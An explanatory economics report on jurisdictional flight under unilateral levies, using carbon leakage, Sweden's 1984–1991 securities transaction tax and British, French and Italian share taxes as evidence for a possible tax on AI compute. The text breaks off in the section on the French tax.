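# Do taxed activities move abroad? Securities trading, carbon emissions and AI compute

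## What does it mean for a taxed activity to leave, and how is that measured?

A unilateral levy is a tax or charge that one jurisdiction imposes while comparable jurisdictions impose a lower one or none. The usual concern is jurisdictional flight, in which the taxed activity moves to a place where the levy does not apply. Two cases dominate the subject, and their results seem to conflict. Sweden taxed securities trading from 1984 to 1991, and much of the trading in the shares of its largest companies moved to London. European governments have charged industry for carbon dioxide since the 1990s, first through carbon taxes and later through tradable permits, and the industry that pays has mostly stayed.

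A government considering a tax on compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, and the chips and data centers that supply it) would want to know which of these outcomes to expect. That depends on facts about chips and data centers, and on what counts as leaving, which is not obvious.

### Three ways for a tax base to shrink

The tax base is what the government taxes, such as a brokerage service, a tonne of CO2 or the revenue of a data center. A tax usually shrinks its base, but not all of the shrinkage is activity that has moved elsewhere. Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, separated three ways investors respond to a tax on their trades. They can trade in another place, trade an untaxed security with much the same payoff, or trade less and accept a portfolio that suits them a little worse. A cement maker facing a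 carbon charge has roughly the same options. It can have a plant abroad make the cement, switch to a material the charge does not cover, or make less.

Only a move abroad counts as flight. Switching to an untaxed product or method at home is local substitution, but it reduces tax receipts in the same way. Sweden had all of these responses at once. Foreign investors in Swedish shares tended to trade abroad, while Swedish investors, who faced a separate tax if they moved funds offshore, tended to trade less. When Sweden extended the tax to bonds in 1989, dealers switched to untaxed domestic contracts and hardly any of the business left the country. An official looking only at the collapse in taxed bond trading could easily have concluded that the market had moved to London.

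Activity can leave without any firm leaving, because a foreign competitor may pick up the orders that a taxed producer loses. Changes in timing can also affect the measurement. Coelho, measuring how traders respond to financial transaction taxes, counts retiming as a separate response, in which people bring transactions forward to beat the start date or hold on to assets they would otherwise have sold. A drop in the first months after a tax begins may therefore partly reflect trading that people moved forward to the months before it.

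### The leakage rate

The usual measure of flight comes from climate policy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in CO2 emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The same ratio works for any taxed activity:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the levy ÷ decrease at home caused by the levy

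Suppose a levy cuts the activity at home by 100 units and raises it abroad by 15. The leakage rate is 15%, and the world total falls by 85.

The leakage ratio leaves out local substitution. Suppose that of the 100 units lost from the home tax base, 15 moved abroad, 25 shifted to an untaxed domestic product and only 60 stopped. Leakage is still 15%, but if the untaxed product does as much harm as the taxed one, harmful activity has fallen by 60 units worldwide, not 85.

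A tax does not reduce an activity worldwide if the leakage rate is 100%, meaning that the activity increases abroad by as much as it falls at home. In a simple case from *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021), a Dutch carbon price cuts emissions from Dutch power stations by one tonne, the Netherlands imports more electricity through the shared European grid, and power stations in neighboring countries emit one tonne more.

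A leakage rate above 100% means the levy makes the worldwide problem worse, which can happen when production moves to dirtier plants. Suppose a country cuts steel output by 100 tonnes, at one tonne of CO2 each, and foreign mills replace 80 of those tonnes at 1.5 tonnes of CO2 each. Emissions fall by 100 tonnes at home and rise by 120 abroad, so the leakage rate for emissions is 120% even though only 80% of the steel production moved. In *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, Babiker (2005) got rates as high as 130% from a simulation of the world economy. He assumed that buyers regard one country's steel as identical to another's, and that a few large firms compete strategically. He also assumed that plants get cheaper to run per unit as they grow, so each shift of production abroad makes the next one more attractive.

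The IPCC thought such outcomes unlikely for two reasons. Transport costs, local market conditions and differences between products all favor producers near their customers, and governments usually exempt or protect the industries most likely to leave. The second reason makes the carbon record a somewhat less reliable guide, because a low leakage rate under a levy with generous exemptions is weak evidence that the exempt industries could not have moved.

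Leakage can also be negative. If home activity drops by 100 and foreign activity drops by 5, the rate is −5% and the world total falls by 105. This can happen when firms under a carbon price develop cleaner methods and others copy them. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of research on carbon permit markets, cites a study of the schemes in Tokyo and neighboring Saitama prefecture, where companies cut emissions at both covered and uncovered sites.

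A carbon leakage rate also doesn't show how much industry has moved abroad, because emissions can leak through two channels, which Fowlie and Reguant distinguish in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* (2018). The first is trade, through which production shifts to other countries. The second is fuel prices. When a large economy burns less coal and oil, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more, so emissions abroad rise even if no factory has moved and no customer has changed supplier. A leakage rate of 15% could therefore reflect a good deal of relocated industry or almost none.

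### When a firm moves

For a single firm the decision comes down to a comparison. It moves when the levy it would save over the life of the investment exceeds the cost of moving plus any lasting cost disadvantage abroad. Write *s* for the levy saved each year, *c* for the extra yearly cost of operating abroad, *T* for the number of years the investment will last and *M* for the one-off cost of moving. The firm goes if

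(*s* − *c*) × *T* > *M*

Suppose a plant pays €10 million a year in levy and has ten years of life left. Producing abroad would cost €4 million a year more, because of freight and a less experienced workforce, and the move itself would cost €80 million. Moving would therefore save €6 million a year, or €60 million over ten years, which is less than the cost of the move, so the firm stays. If it discounts future savings at 8% a year, the €60 million is worth only about €40 million today, which strengthens the case for staying. Doubt about whether the levy will last also favors staying, because a firm that expects repeal in three years should count only three years of savings.

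The cost of moving, *c*, is higher for firms that rely on things they cannot take with them, such as skilled workers, mineral deposits and the advantages of having related firms nearby. Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2012), in *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk*, give Swiss watchmaking as an example. The cost of moving also includes the cost of leaving the current location. Dewit, Görg and Temouri (2018), in *Employment Protection and Firm Relocation*, found that when a country tightened its employment protection laws, firms there became less likely to relocate abroad.

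Martin and colleagues also stress that relocation is an all-or-nothing choice that depends on total profit, not on the cost of the last unit produced. Free permits don't weaken a firm's incentive to pollute less, because it can sell every permit it does not use. But they raise its total profit, which can be enough to keep it from leaving if it would lose the permits by doing so.

If the plant does not exist yet, the firm must pay to build it somewhere. If construction costs about the same in both countries, *M* is close to zero, and the firm builds abroad as soon as the levy exceeds the €4 million yearly disadvantage. It moves an existing plant only when the levy exceeds €12 million (the €4 million, plus the €80 million spread over ten years). If the levy is between those two figures, the firm keeps the old plant where it is but builds its replacement abroad.

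An early measurement can miss most of a levy's effect, because output figures may show no change for years while the investment that would have replaced aging plants goes elsewhere. The carbon evidence somewhat fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what happened after permit markets opened. They found no statistically significant effect on trade in goods or on transfers of emissions within firms, but a significant one on where firms invest. That finding rests on four studies, some of which use foreign subsidiaries as a proxy for emissions, and a firm can open a subsidiary abroad for many reasons without producing less at home. The investment result is consistent with the arithmetic above, but it doesn't establish how much activity moved.

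Share trading is at the other extreme. An investor can avoid a tax on Stockholm brokers by using one in London, without building a new plant, so *M* is tiny and even a modest saving is enough to make the move worthwhile.

### What the levy was for

How much flight matters depends on what the government wanted. In the earlier example, the levy shrank its base by 100 units, of which 15 moved abroad, 25 became an untaxed local product and 60 stopped.

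If the aim was revenue, the treasury has lost the levy on all 100, wherever they went. Flight is still the worst of the three for public finances overall, because a dealer who writes a different contract in Stockholm keeps paying Swedish income tax, while one who moves to London mostly does not.

If the tax was meant to cut a worldwide harm, it succeeded with the 60 units that stopped and failed with the 15 that moved. Whether it succeeded with the 25 that switched to a substitute depends on how harmful the substitute is. The leakage rate makes most sense for a tax with this aim. Climate policy is the clearest example, because a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted.

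A government may instead want less of the activity on its own territory, in which case the 15 units that went abroad count toward the goal. Sweden's tax partly had this aim. Campbell and Froot report that its supporters in the labor movement did not regard trading as bad in itself, but objected that bright young people earned so much for work that seemed unproductive. A broker's move to London is not obviously a failure of the tax for someone with that complaint. Campbell and Froot conclude that a securities tax will disappoint both those who want revenue and those who want less trading if investors go offshore or into untaxed assets. They are right about those two aims. People who call the Swedish tax a failure should say which aim they mean, as should people who judge a levy on compute, which could serve any of the three.

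### The comparison nobody can observe

The phrase "caused by the levy" appears twice in the leakage formula and is the main reason leakage is hard to measure. Fowlie and Reguant define leakage as the foreign increase that the domestic rule causes. The US Congressional Budget Office's working paper *International Trade and Carbon Leakage* (2013) defines it as foreign increases "that would not otherwise have occurred". Both definitions require a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the levy.

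Suppose home activity falls from 1,000 units to 920 after a levy, while foreign activity rises from 500 to 540. A before-and-after comparison gives 40 ÷ 80, or 50% leakage. But if the industry was growing everywhere, home activity might have reached 1,020 without the levy and foreign activity 525, though neither figure can be observed. In that case, the levy caused a fall of 100 at home and a rise of 15 abroad, so leakage is 15%.

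An ex post study, which measures what happened after a levy took effect, usually estimates those missing figures from firms or places that the levy did not cover. But other things change at the same time. Several studies of the European carbon market found that recession, demand and electricity prices affected trade more than the carbon price did. Sometimes the data are missing. Campbell and Froot had no figures on where investors traded Swedish shares before 1988, four years after the tax began, so they could not show how much of the London trading predated the tax.

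An ex ante model, which simulates a levy's effects in advance, avoids this problem because the researcher can run the same model economy with and without the levy. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as Babiker's 130% did. Fowlie and Reguant reduce the problem to a product of three quantities: emissions per unit of foreign output, the amount of foreign output, and how much that output responds to costs in the taxing country. Suppose foreign mills make 1,000 tonnes, emit two tonnes of CO2 per tonne, and raise output by 0.5% for every 1% rise in home costs. A levy that raises home costs by 10% then adds 50 tonnes of foreign output and 100 tonnes of CO2.

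Responsiveness is the hardest of these figures to estimate. In earlier work with a third economist, Fowlie and Reguant inferred it from past differences between domestic and foreign energy costs, using close to 200 plausible versions of the calculation. The direction of the effect was stable across versions, but its size varied. For US cement, their estimates of how imports respond mostly fell between about 2.5 and 4.8, while other researchers, who used transport and trade costs, got an estimate with the opposite sign, −0.64. Regulators have mostly given up on estimating responsiveness and use the share of an industry's output that crosses borders as a proxy.

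Researchers can also ask firms directly. Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturers in six European countries about how they would respond to future carbon pricing. In most industries, managers expected on average to cut production or employment by well under 10%, and the average firm did not expect to close and leave Europe in any industry. Managers had a motive to exaggerate, because European rules gave free permits to industries at risk of leaving, so the low answers are easier to believe than high ones would have been.

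## What happened when Sweden taxed securities trading from 1984 to 1991?

The Swedish parliament taxed share trading from 1 January 1984, over the objections of the Finance Ministry and business. Buyer and seller each paid 0.5% of the price, so buying a share and later selling it cost an investor 1%. An earlier stamp duty, introduced in 1908, cost buyers 0.3% and lasted until the end of 1978 (Barr and Sellin, *Throwing sand in the gears*). Barr and Sellin, who were economists at Sweden's central bank, think the budget deficit was the main economic reason for the new tax. But a tax on shareholders' wealth could have raised the money without distorting trade, and they suspect that the government chose to tax trading because the unions resented high pay and profits in a fast-growing financial sector.

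The rates changed as follows:

| From | Shares, round trip | Bonds and bills, round trip |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 1% | none |
| July 1986 | 2% | none |
| January 1989 | 2% | up to 0.03% |
| 15 April 1990 | 2% | none |
| January 1991 | 1% | none |
| 1 December 1991 | none | none |

Dealers, who buy and sell on their own account to keep a market going, at first paid no tax on trades with one another. The government later taxed those trades at half the normal rate. Campbell and Froot date this change to early 1987, but Barr and Sellin date it to January 1989.

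### A tax on brokers

Sweden taxed the Swedish broker's service, whereas Britain's stamp duty falls on the legal transfer of a British share. Campbell and Froot connect Sweden's choice with the complaint about brokers' pay. The tax worked like a sales tax on broking. Trades between dealers were exempt at first because they counted as an intermediate step. People who gave away or inherited shares used no broker and owed nothing. An investor who traded without an intermediary paid only if the trades exceeded SEK 500,000 in a year.

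Any sizable trade inside Sweden, or between a Swede and a foreigner, required a registered broker, so Swedes could not easily avoid using one. Foreigners trading with each other abroad did not need one. Suppose that in 1988 an American fund wanted to sell SEK 10 million of shares in Ericsson, the telephone equipment maker. If it sold through a Stockholm broker, the fund and the buyer would each owe SEK 100,000 in tax. If it sold to a London dealer, who then sold to a German insurer, no Swedish broker would be involved and nobody would owe the tax. The insurer would get the same shares and dividends as if it had bought through Stockholm.

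A Swedish investor who wanted to avoid the tax by trading abroad had to set up a company or a legal residence there, and the government taxed money moved offshore at three times the rate on a round trip (a purchase and a sale) in shares. At the 1986 rate this was 6%, so the investor had to make three untaxed round trips abroad to recover the tax on moving the money. An active trader might have done so, but most savers would have been better off trading less.

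### Where the share trading went

The best evidence on how foreigners responded comes from Frank Russell Securities, a firm that tracked the trading costs of large American institutions. Its records cover more than two million transactions in many countries from 1987 to 1992. Campbell and Froot used them to calculate the Swedish tax the institutions paid on a round trip. In 1987 it was 1.36% of the value traded, or 68% of the statutory 2%. By 1990 it had fallen to 0.26%, or 13%, although the rate on shares had not changed. Their commissions stayed about the same. They also traded Swedish shares roughly as often as before, relative to their trading in the United States and 16 other markets. The tax therefore changed how these institutions traded but had little effect on how much. Some of the trades may still have taken place in Stockholm, since an institution could avoid the tax there too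 by finding a way to trade without a Swedish broker.

This took a long time. In the tax's fourth year, after the rate had doubled, the American institutions were still paying two-thirds of it. Moving cost each investor little, but only once dealers abroad were ready to trade Swedish shares in quantity. Campbell and Froot make a similar point, that brokerage firms need time to build capacity and expertise in a new place.

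Campbell and Froot also had figures from the Swedish central bank on where investors traded the shares of large Swedish companies. The table gives Stockholm's percentage of the combined turnover in Stockholm, London and New York, averaged across companies. The right-hand column excludes shares that Swedish law reserved for Swedish owners.

| Year | All shares | Shares open to foreigners |
|---|---|---|
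| 1988 | 61% | 47% |
| 1989 | 57% | 42% |
| 1990 | 56% | 42% |
| 1991 | 52% | 40% |
| 1992 | 56% | 50% |

Stockholm did worse in the shares that foreigners could own, which fits the American records. The gap between the columns was 14 points in 1988 and 12 in 1991, then shrank to 6 in 1992, the first full year without the tax. This drop is probably the strongest sign in the location data that the tax itself was keeping foreigners away.

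The share of trading that took place in Stockholm varied widely by company. For Ericsson, Sweden's most heavily traded company, it was 27% in 1988, 23% in 1989 and 41% by 1992. For Gambro, a maker of medical equipment, it was 97% in 1988. Both companies' shares carried the same 2% tax, so the tax alone can't explain the difference. Most likely, foreigners wanted Ericsson enough for London dealers to make a market in it. The table's averages count every company equally, and the set of companies changes (13 in 1988, 16 in 1989). Since Ericsson was both the most traded company and among those that traded most abroad, the share of all trading by value that took place abroad was probably higher than the table implies.

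The series starts only in 1988, when the tax had been at its full rate for a year and a half.

### Prices, turnover and volatility

Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied daily and weekly returns on a Swedish share index from 1980 to 1987, covering four years before the tax and four years with it. Share prices and turnover fell when the tax began, but volatility did not. He also concluded that a large proportion of trading moved to London when the rate rose to 2% in 1986.

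The price evidence comes mainly from two days. The index fell 2.2% on 24 October 1983, when the government announced the tax, and 0.8% on 11 March 1986, when it announced the increase. The 1983 fall is about as large as the expected cost of the tax to shareholders. If a fifth of all shares change hands each year, a 1% tax on each change costs shareholders 0.2% of the market's value a year, which has a present value of 2.5% of the market at a discount rate of 8%. By the same reasoning, the second 1% should have lowered the index about as much as the first, but the index fell only about a third as much. Investors may already have expected to trade in London. But the 1986 increase was also part of a larger budget package, and two days are too little evidence to draw much from the difference.

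Some economists had hoped that a trading tax would make prices steadier by driving out short-term speculators, and the Swedish government also made this argument, though not prominently. Barr and Sellin tested it on share returns from 1970 to 1995 and Treasury bill returns from 1985 to 1994. They found no effect on volatility once they accounted for real returns having far more extreme days than a bell curve allows. When they assumed a bell curve, the tax seemed to make shares more volatile and bills less so. Swan and Westerholm, in *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices*, studied the abolition of the tax and found that volatility declines when trading gets cheaper. However, they measured volatility by the gap between a day's highest and lowest prices. That gap partly reflects the difference between the prices at which dealers buy and sell, which tends to narrow when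 trading costs fall. Barr and Sellin's method is less exposed to this problem, and their result is close to Umlauf's.

The effect on turnover in Stockholm is much less disputed. Swan and Westerholm summarize a 1990 study by Lindgren and Westlund, who used quarterly data from 1970 to 1988 and counted the cost of trading as 0.9% plus the tax. Lindgren and Westlund estimated that cutting the tax from 2% to 1%, and so the total cost from 2.9% to 1.9%, would increase trading by 43% to 70%. This is a large response, but it doesn't show how much trading had moved abroad, because turnover in Stockholm falls by the same amount whether a trade moves to London or never happens.

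Trading after the repeal gives a rough idea of how much the tax had suppressed trading and how much it had moved abroad. According to Swan and Westerholm, yearly turnover in Stockholm rose from about 18% of the market's value to about 30% within 14.5 months of the final repeal. But in Campbell and Froot's figures, Stockholm's share of trading in large companies was 56% in both 1990 and 1992. If trading in those companies grew about as fast as the market as a whole, trading abroad must have grown at a similar pace, and little of the extra business in Stockholm had come back from London. In that case, either the tax had mostly suppressed trading, or the trading it had moved abroad stayed there after repeal. This inference relies on two data sets that cover different companies, and trading may have grown for reasons unrelated to the tax.

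Swan and Westerholm also connect abolition with price rises of 7.5% for the first cut and 9.7% for the second. Prices rose only moderately around the announcements, and most of the rise came later. Their 14.5-month period includes the currency crisis of autumn 1992, when Sweden gave up its fixed exchange rate, so it is hard to attribute the later rise to a tax cut.

Small companies had different problems from Ericsson's. Barr and Sellin found that liquidity in Stockholm, meaning how easily an investor can sell without moving the price, fell most for small and medium-sized companies. Those companies could hardly rely on London dealers to make up for it. When the government repealed the share tax, it cited their difficulty in raising capital, along with small investors and the coming European single market. The budget was also balanced by then.

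### Bonds stayed in Sweden

The bond tax followed news in early 1987 that the city of Stockholm had lost SEK 450 million on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurance company Folksam SEK 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Swedish Trade Union Council, blamed the money markets and proposed taxing them in September 1987. The government said it wanted to treat bonds and shares the same way, and from January 1989 it taxed trades in both bonds and bills (government debt that falls due within about a year). Buyer and seller each paid 0.015% on a bond with five years or more to run, and 0.0005% on the shortest bills. The rates were meant to make an investor who bought one long bond pay about as much as one who bought a series of short bills.

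Trading still fell sharply. Campbell and Froot report that in the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987, trading in bond and bill futures was about 98% below, and options trading had almost disappeared. Trading in bills fell by only about 20%. Barr and Sellin report that money market turnover fell 70%, from SEK 1,750 billion in 1988 to SEK 532 billion in 1989, and attribute much of the drop to the tax. One of Sweden's two options exchanges closed.

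Much of the fall in futures trading came before the tax took effect in January 1989. Traders hold futures partly because they can get out of them quickly. Once they expected the market to be thin in 1989, they had a reason to leave in 1988, and each departure made the market thinner. Comparing December 1988 with January 1989 would therefore miss a large part of the tax's effect.

Trading in bond futures moved to other Swedish contracts. A bond future is an agreement, made on an exchange, to buy or sell a bond at a set price on a later date. Two banks can sign much the same agreement privately, and in the Swedish money market they did so through forward-rate agreements, which fix an interest rate in advance and were not taxed. By mid-1989 dealers had standardized these agreements to expire on the same dates as the futures they replaced. Dealers also switched to swaps, in which two parties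 exchange streams of interest payments, and to variable-rate notes, which they could trade with each other without a broker. Each substitute left the investor with nearly the same position as before.

Investors were free to trade Swedish bonds in London. Campbell and Froot say trading didn't move there because foreigners were not very active in the Swedish money market and local substitutes were even cheaper than trading abroad. They think trading might have moved offshore if the tax had lasted longer. After the government repealed the tax in April 1990, trading in bonds, bills and futures recovered.

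The Finance Ministry had expected the bond tax to raise SEK 1,500 million a year. It raised about 50 million a year on average, or about 3% of the forecast, and 80 million in 1989. *The figure 3% expected revenue*, by the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse, applies that percentage to Sweden's financial transaction tax in general, but it matches only the bond tax. Avoidance explains most of the shortfall, but the forecast may also have been too high. Even at the top rate of 0.03% a round trip, the forecast required SEK 5,000 billion of trading a year, almost three times Barr and Sellin's turnover figure for 1988. Futures trading would account for some of the difference if that figure excludes it.

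Investors could deduct the tax they paid on share trades from their capital gains tax, so the treasury gained less than the amount collected.

### London was taking everyone's shares

The press usually tells all this as a single story. A typical article, *Sweden’s failed Tobin tax experiment* in the London business newspaper City AM, claims that the taxes ruined the share, bond and derivative markets and that "business flocked to London". (A Tobin tax, named after the economist James Tobin, is a tax on financial transactions.) The article adds that 60% of the trades in the 11 most traded Swedish shares moved to London when the rate doubled in 1986, and that over half of all Swedish share trading had gone by 1990.

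City AM is wrong about bonds. Given Ericsson's figures, its 60% could be about right as the share of trading in the largest companies that took place abroad. But "moved" implies that the trading had been in Stockholm before, and the American institutions were still paying 68% of the tax in 1987. The claim about 1990 is harder to defend. According to the Bank of England's *Global equity turnover* (May 1991), London's turnover in Swedish shares in 1990 was 54% of turnover on the Stockholm exchange, or about 35% of the two cities' combined trading.

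Not all of that 35% is due to the tax, either. In 1986, the year Sweden doubled its rate, the London Stock Exchange opened SEAQ International, a screen-based market for foreign shares. According to Pagano (1997), in *The Changing Microstructure of European Equity Markets*, designated dealers had to quote buying and selling prices for each foreign share, and an institution could telephone one of them during the trading day and sell a very large block at once. Most continental exchanges still ran short auctions, with licensed brokers and fixed commissions. Britain charged no stamp duty on foreign shares. Licht (1997), in *Stock Market Integration in Europe*, adds that London dealers had to reveal less about their trades, which suited anyone selling a large block, and that many foreign banks were already in London.

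So London took business from exchanges all over Europe. The Bank of England gives London's turnover in each country's shares as a percentage of turnover at home:

| Shares | Q1 1990 | Q2 1990 | Q3 1990 | Q4 1990 | Q1 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 39.5 | 64.9 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Dutch | 38.3 | 49.8 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 52.9 |
| French | 26.9 | 26.8 | 25.3 | 26.3 | 29.5 |
| German | 12.5 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 10.3 |

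For 1990 as a whole, the figure was 54% for Sweden, 51% for the Netherlands, 26% for France and 12% for Germany. The estimated effect of the tax therefore depends heavily on which country is used for comparison. The tax accounts for 3 of Sweden's 54 points if an untaxed Sweden would have looked like the Netherlands, and 42 if it would have looked like Germany. These comparisons probably understate the tax's effect, because the other three countries also taxed share trading for some or all of 1990.

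The Dutch government abolished its turnover tax and fixed commissions in July 1990, and London's share of Dutch trading then grew. Germany abolished its turnover taxes at the start of 1991 and got a little business back. The Bank of England concluded that once trading has moved, it takes strong positive reasons to bring it home. This may be why Stockholm's recovery after 1991 was only partial. Another possible explanation is that tax was never the main reason for trading in London.

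London's figures are inflated as well. Pagano explains that when a customer sells a block, the dealer who buys it may resell pieces to other dealers, and London counted every one of these trades. An auction that matches a buyer with a seller records only one. London dealers also often reported trades they had carried out on the home exchange. Campbell and Froot's averages include London turnover, so they probably understate Stockholm's share.

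Some of the London trading would not have happened elsewhere. Pagano points out that many American institutions had avoided the slow auctions on European exchanges, and began to buy European shares in the late 1980s because they could now trade large blocks with a dealer. He and a co-author studied 12 Italian shares from 1982 to 1990 and found that the start of London trading had no statistically significant effect on total trading in Milan, although a few heavily traded shares lost business there. A study of Belgian shares found that London trading increased trading in Brussels. Nobody appears to have done a similar study for Sweden, where the tax gave investors an extra reason to leave. But at least part of the London turnover in Ericsson was probably business that Stockholm had never had.

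The recovery also has other possible explanations. The Stockholm exchange introduced electronic trading in June 1990, and the Bank of England thought that this had already brought some business home. London's figure for Swedish shares fell from 65% in the second quarter of 1990 to 50% in the fourth, before the government cut the tax on ordinary share trades. Similarly, London's percentage for Italian shares rose until 1991 and then fell after Milan switched to electronic trading. Pagano cites a market consensus that London's percentage for French shares fell from about 25–30% in 1990–91 to 5–15% by the mid-1990s. According to Licht, several London dealers also stopped trading continental shares because they were losing money on them.

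Barr and Sellin say that the move of trading offshore, to New York and Oslo as well as London, became especially evident after Sweden lifted its capital controls, which happened before it repealed the bond tax in 1990. This would help to explain why Stockholm kept losing trading to markets abroad from 1988 to 1990 while the tax on shares stayed at 2%.

The American records measure the tax that foreign institutions actually paid, so they are strong evidence that these institutions avoided it. There is only weak evidence on how much of London's trading in Swedish securities was due to the tax.

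Later writers have argued more about the design of the tax than about how much trading left Sweden. Persaud (2012), in *The Economic Consequences of the EU Proposal for a Financial Transaction Tax*, supports such taxes but calls the Swedish one "fatally flawed" because the government collected it through local brokers instead of taxing the transfer of ownership. He describes Swedish residents escaping it by buying foreign securities that represented Swedish shares. Campbell and Froot's evidence suggests that mainly foreigners escaped it, since residents had to pay to get their money out. Campbell and Froot were skeptical about how much a trading tax could raise, but they identify the same flaw as Persaud and prefer the British design. The American institutions that had nearly stopped paying the Swedish tax by 1990 went on paying the British duty at close to the full rate.

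A tax on ownership would not have made the bond tax work, though. Persaud notes that bonds used to be harder to tax than shares because many had no register of owners. Much of the Swedish business also moved to forward-rate agreements and swaps, which transfer no ownership.

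## Why have share-trading taxes in Britain, France and Italy lasted?

Britain taxed share purchases at 2% in 1963 and still taxes them, now at 0.5%. France began in 2012 and Italy in 2013, and both have raised their rates since the start of 2025. All three governments tax purchases of shares in their own country's companies, wherever the buyer, seller and broker are. Sweden instead taxed the use of Swedish brokers, and Campbell and Froot think this explains most of the difference between how the British and Swedish taxes fared. An investor who wants Volvo shares has no exact substitute for them, but a London broker can serve that investor almost as well as one in Stockholm.

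Campbell and Froot mention two cases similar to Sweden's. A Finnish tax sent much of the trading in Finnish shares to London before the government dropped the tax in 1992, and a Tokyo tax on futures sent business to Osaka and Singapore.

### A tax on the share register

Britain's stamp duty began as a charge for an official stamp, without which the transfer of a share had no legal effect. Buyers had a strong reason to pay it, because otherwise they risked their legal title to the shares. In 1986 the government added a second tax at the same rate, the stamp duty reserve tax, to cover purchases that were never entered in a company's share register. Before then, for example, an investor who bought shares and resold them within the London exchange's two-week settlement period paid no duty.

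Suppose an American fund sells £10 million of shares in a British company to a German insurer through a dealer in New York. To get its name on the company's register, the insurer must pay £50,000 in tax, just as it would if it bought the shares in London. But the British authorities don't try to collect the reserve tax on deals between two foreign investors, so a sale that is never entered on the register can go untaxed.

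The American institutions that learned to avoid the Swedish tax kept paying close to the full British rate when they bought British shares. But their records leave out depositary receipts and derivatives, the two main ways around stamp duty, so the records do not show how many institutions avoided the duty by switching to either.

The revenue figures are better evidence that the tax worked. Trading in British shares in London totalled £216.9 billion in 1992. A 0.5% charge on all of it would have raised about £1,085 million. The government collected £830 million in the 1992–93 tax year, roughly three-quarters of that amount. Exemptions for charities and for market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell) account for the difference.

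The duty probably reduced trading, perhaps by a lot. It made up about half the total cost of buying a British share, and several studies put the long-run fall in turnover at 10% to 17% for every 10% rise in trading costs. On those estimates, turnover was less than half what it would have been without the duty. Campbell and Froot give these estimates little weight. One study began by estimating 37 coefficients from 83 observations, and none properly accounts for how easily investors could switch to untaxed alternatives. A cruder comparison gives a smaller gap. In 1992, London's turnover relative to market value was 62% of the American figure.

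### Depositary receipts and derivatives

A depositary receipt is a certificate that stands for a share. A bank holds British shares in its own name and issues receipts for them, and the receipts trade in New York in dollars. The bank stays on the share register when the receipts are sold, so no new owner is registered and no duty is owed. Without a countermeasure, a large investor could convert its shares into receipts once and never pay duty again.

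Britain charges 1.5%, three times its normal rate, when shares are converted into receipts, because later trades in the receipts are untaxed. The tax on converting £10 million of shares is £150,000, while the tax on each later purchase of the shares themselves would have been £50,000. Converting therefore saves tax only if the receipts change hands more than three times. The same rate applies when a holder turns registered shares into bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. This mattered for Eurotunnel, the operator of the Channel Tunnel, which issued registered shares in Britain and bearer shares in France.

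The triple tax rate on converting British shares into depositary receipts slows the shift to trading receipts but does not stop it. In the second half of 1992, investors traded £24.3 billion of these receipts, which was 16% of all trading in British shares and receipts. More than half of the receipt trading took place in the United States.

Derivatives are harder to tax. Britain does not tax futures, and it taxes options only when the holder uses them to buy shares. Trading in futures on the main London share index grew by 52% in 1992, though the duty is unlikely to be the only reason. René Stulz, in a comment published with Campbell and Froot's paper, describes another way to avoid the tax. An investor agrees with a bank to swap the returns on one company's shares for the returns on another's. The investor has in effect sold the first company's shares, but no shares change owner. Such a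 contract costs about the same to draw up whatever its size, so it suits large investors, while small ones still pay the tax.

Campbell and Froot argue that no single tax rate on derivatives would be equivalent to the tax on shares, because investors use derivatives in different ways. An investor can imitate owning a share by trading options often, so even a low tax on each trade adds up. Someone who wants insurance against a fall in the share price buys just one option, so the same tax hardly matters.

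They expected such substitutes to erode the tax over time, and suspected that this was already why the rate had fallen from 2% to 0.5% between 1984 and 1986. In 1990 the government announced that it would abolish stamp duty once the London exchange had an electronic settlement system called Taurus. The project collapsed in 1993 and the duty stayed, so luck as well as design helped it survive.

### Taxing French and Italian companies

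The French National Assembly passed its tax on 14 March 2012, to start on 1 August. It applies to purchases of shares in listed companies with a registered office in France and a market value above €1 billion, and the rate is the same whether the buyer is in Paris, London or Frankfurt. Parliament doubled the planned rate to 0.2% the day before the tax took effect. Euroclear France, which settles trades in French shares, collects the tax, according to *Financial Transaction Tax* (2025), a study by AMAFI, an association of French financial firms.

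France exempts market makers and taxes other investors only on the shares they have added by the end of the day. Suppose a fund buys €10 million of one French share in the morning and sells €8 million of it in the afternoon. At today's rate of 0.4%, it owes €8,000 on the remaining €2 million. If it had waited until the next day to sell, it would have owed €40,000. An investor who sells everything bought that day owes nothing. Investors can also avoid the tax with contracts for difference, which pay the change in a share's price without transferring the share. France has no triple rate, but it has taxed purchases of depositary receipts directly since December 2012.

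Italy's tax covers companies worth more than €500 million and, like France's, applies to the day's net purchases. Unlike France, Italy taxes private deals at twice the rate of deals on an exchange, and it taxes derivatives based on Italian shares on a separate scale.

### How much trading fell, and where it went

France offered a good test because it taxed some shares but not similar ones. Researchers compared how trading in the taxed and untaxed shares changed over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. The gap between the two changes is the effect of the tax, provided that trading in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that the tax didn't affect the untaxed shares.

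Hemmelgarn, Nicodème and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Transaction Taxes in the European Union*, reviewed the early studies of the French tax and put the fall in trading at close to 20%. Each study compared the taxed shares with a different group of shares. Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta used French companies too small to qualify; Meyer, Wagener and Weinhardt used British shares; Gomber and colleagues, in *Securities Transaction Tax in France*, used German shares; and Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial transaction taxes, market composition, and liquidity*, used mainly Dutch shares. France's market regulator and the European Commission, which allowed for an unusually quiet first month, estimated the fall at about 10%.

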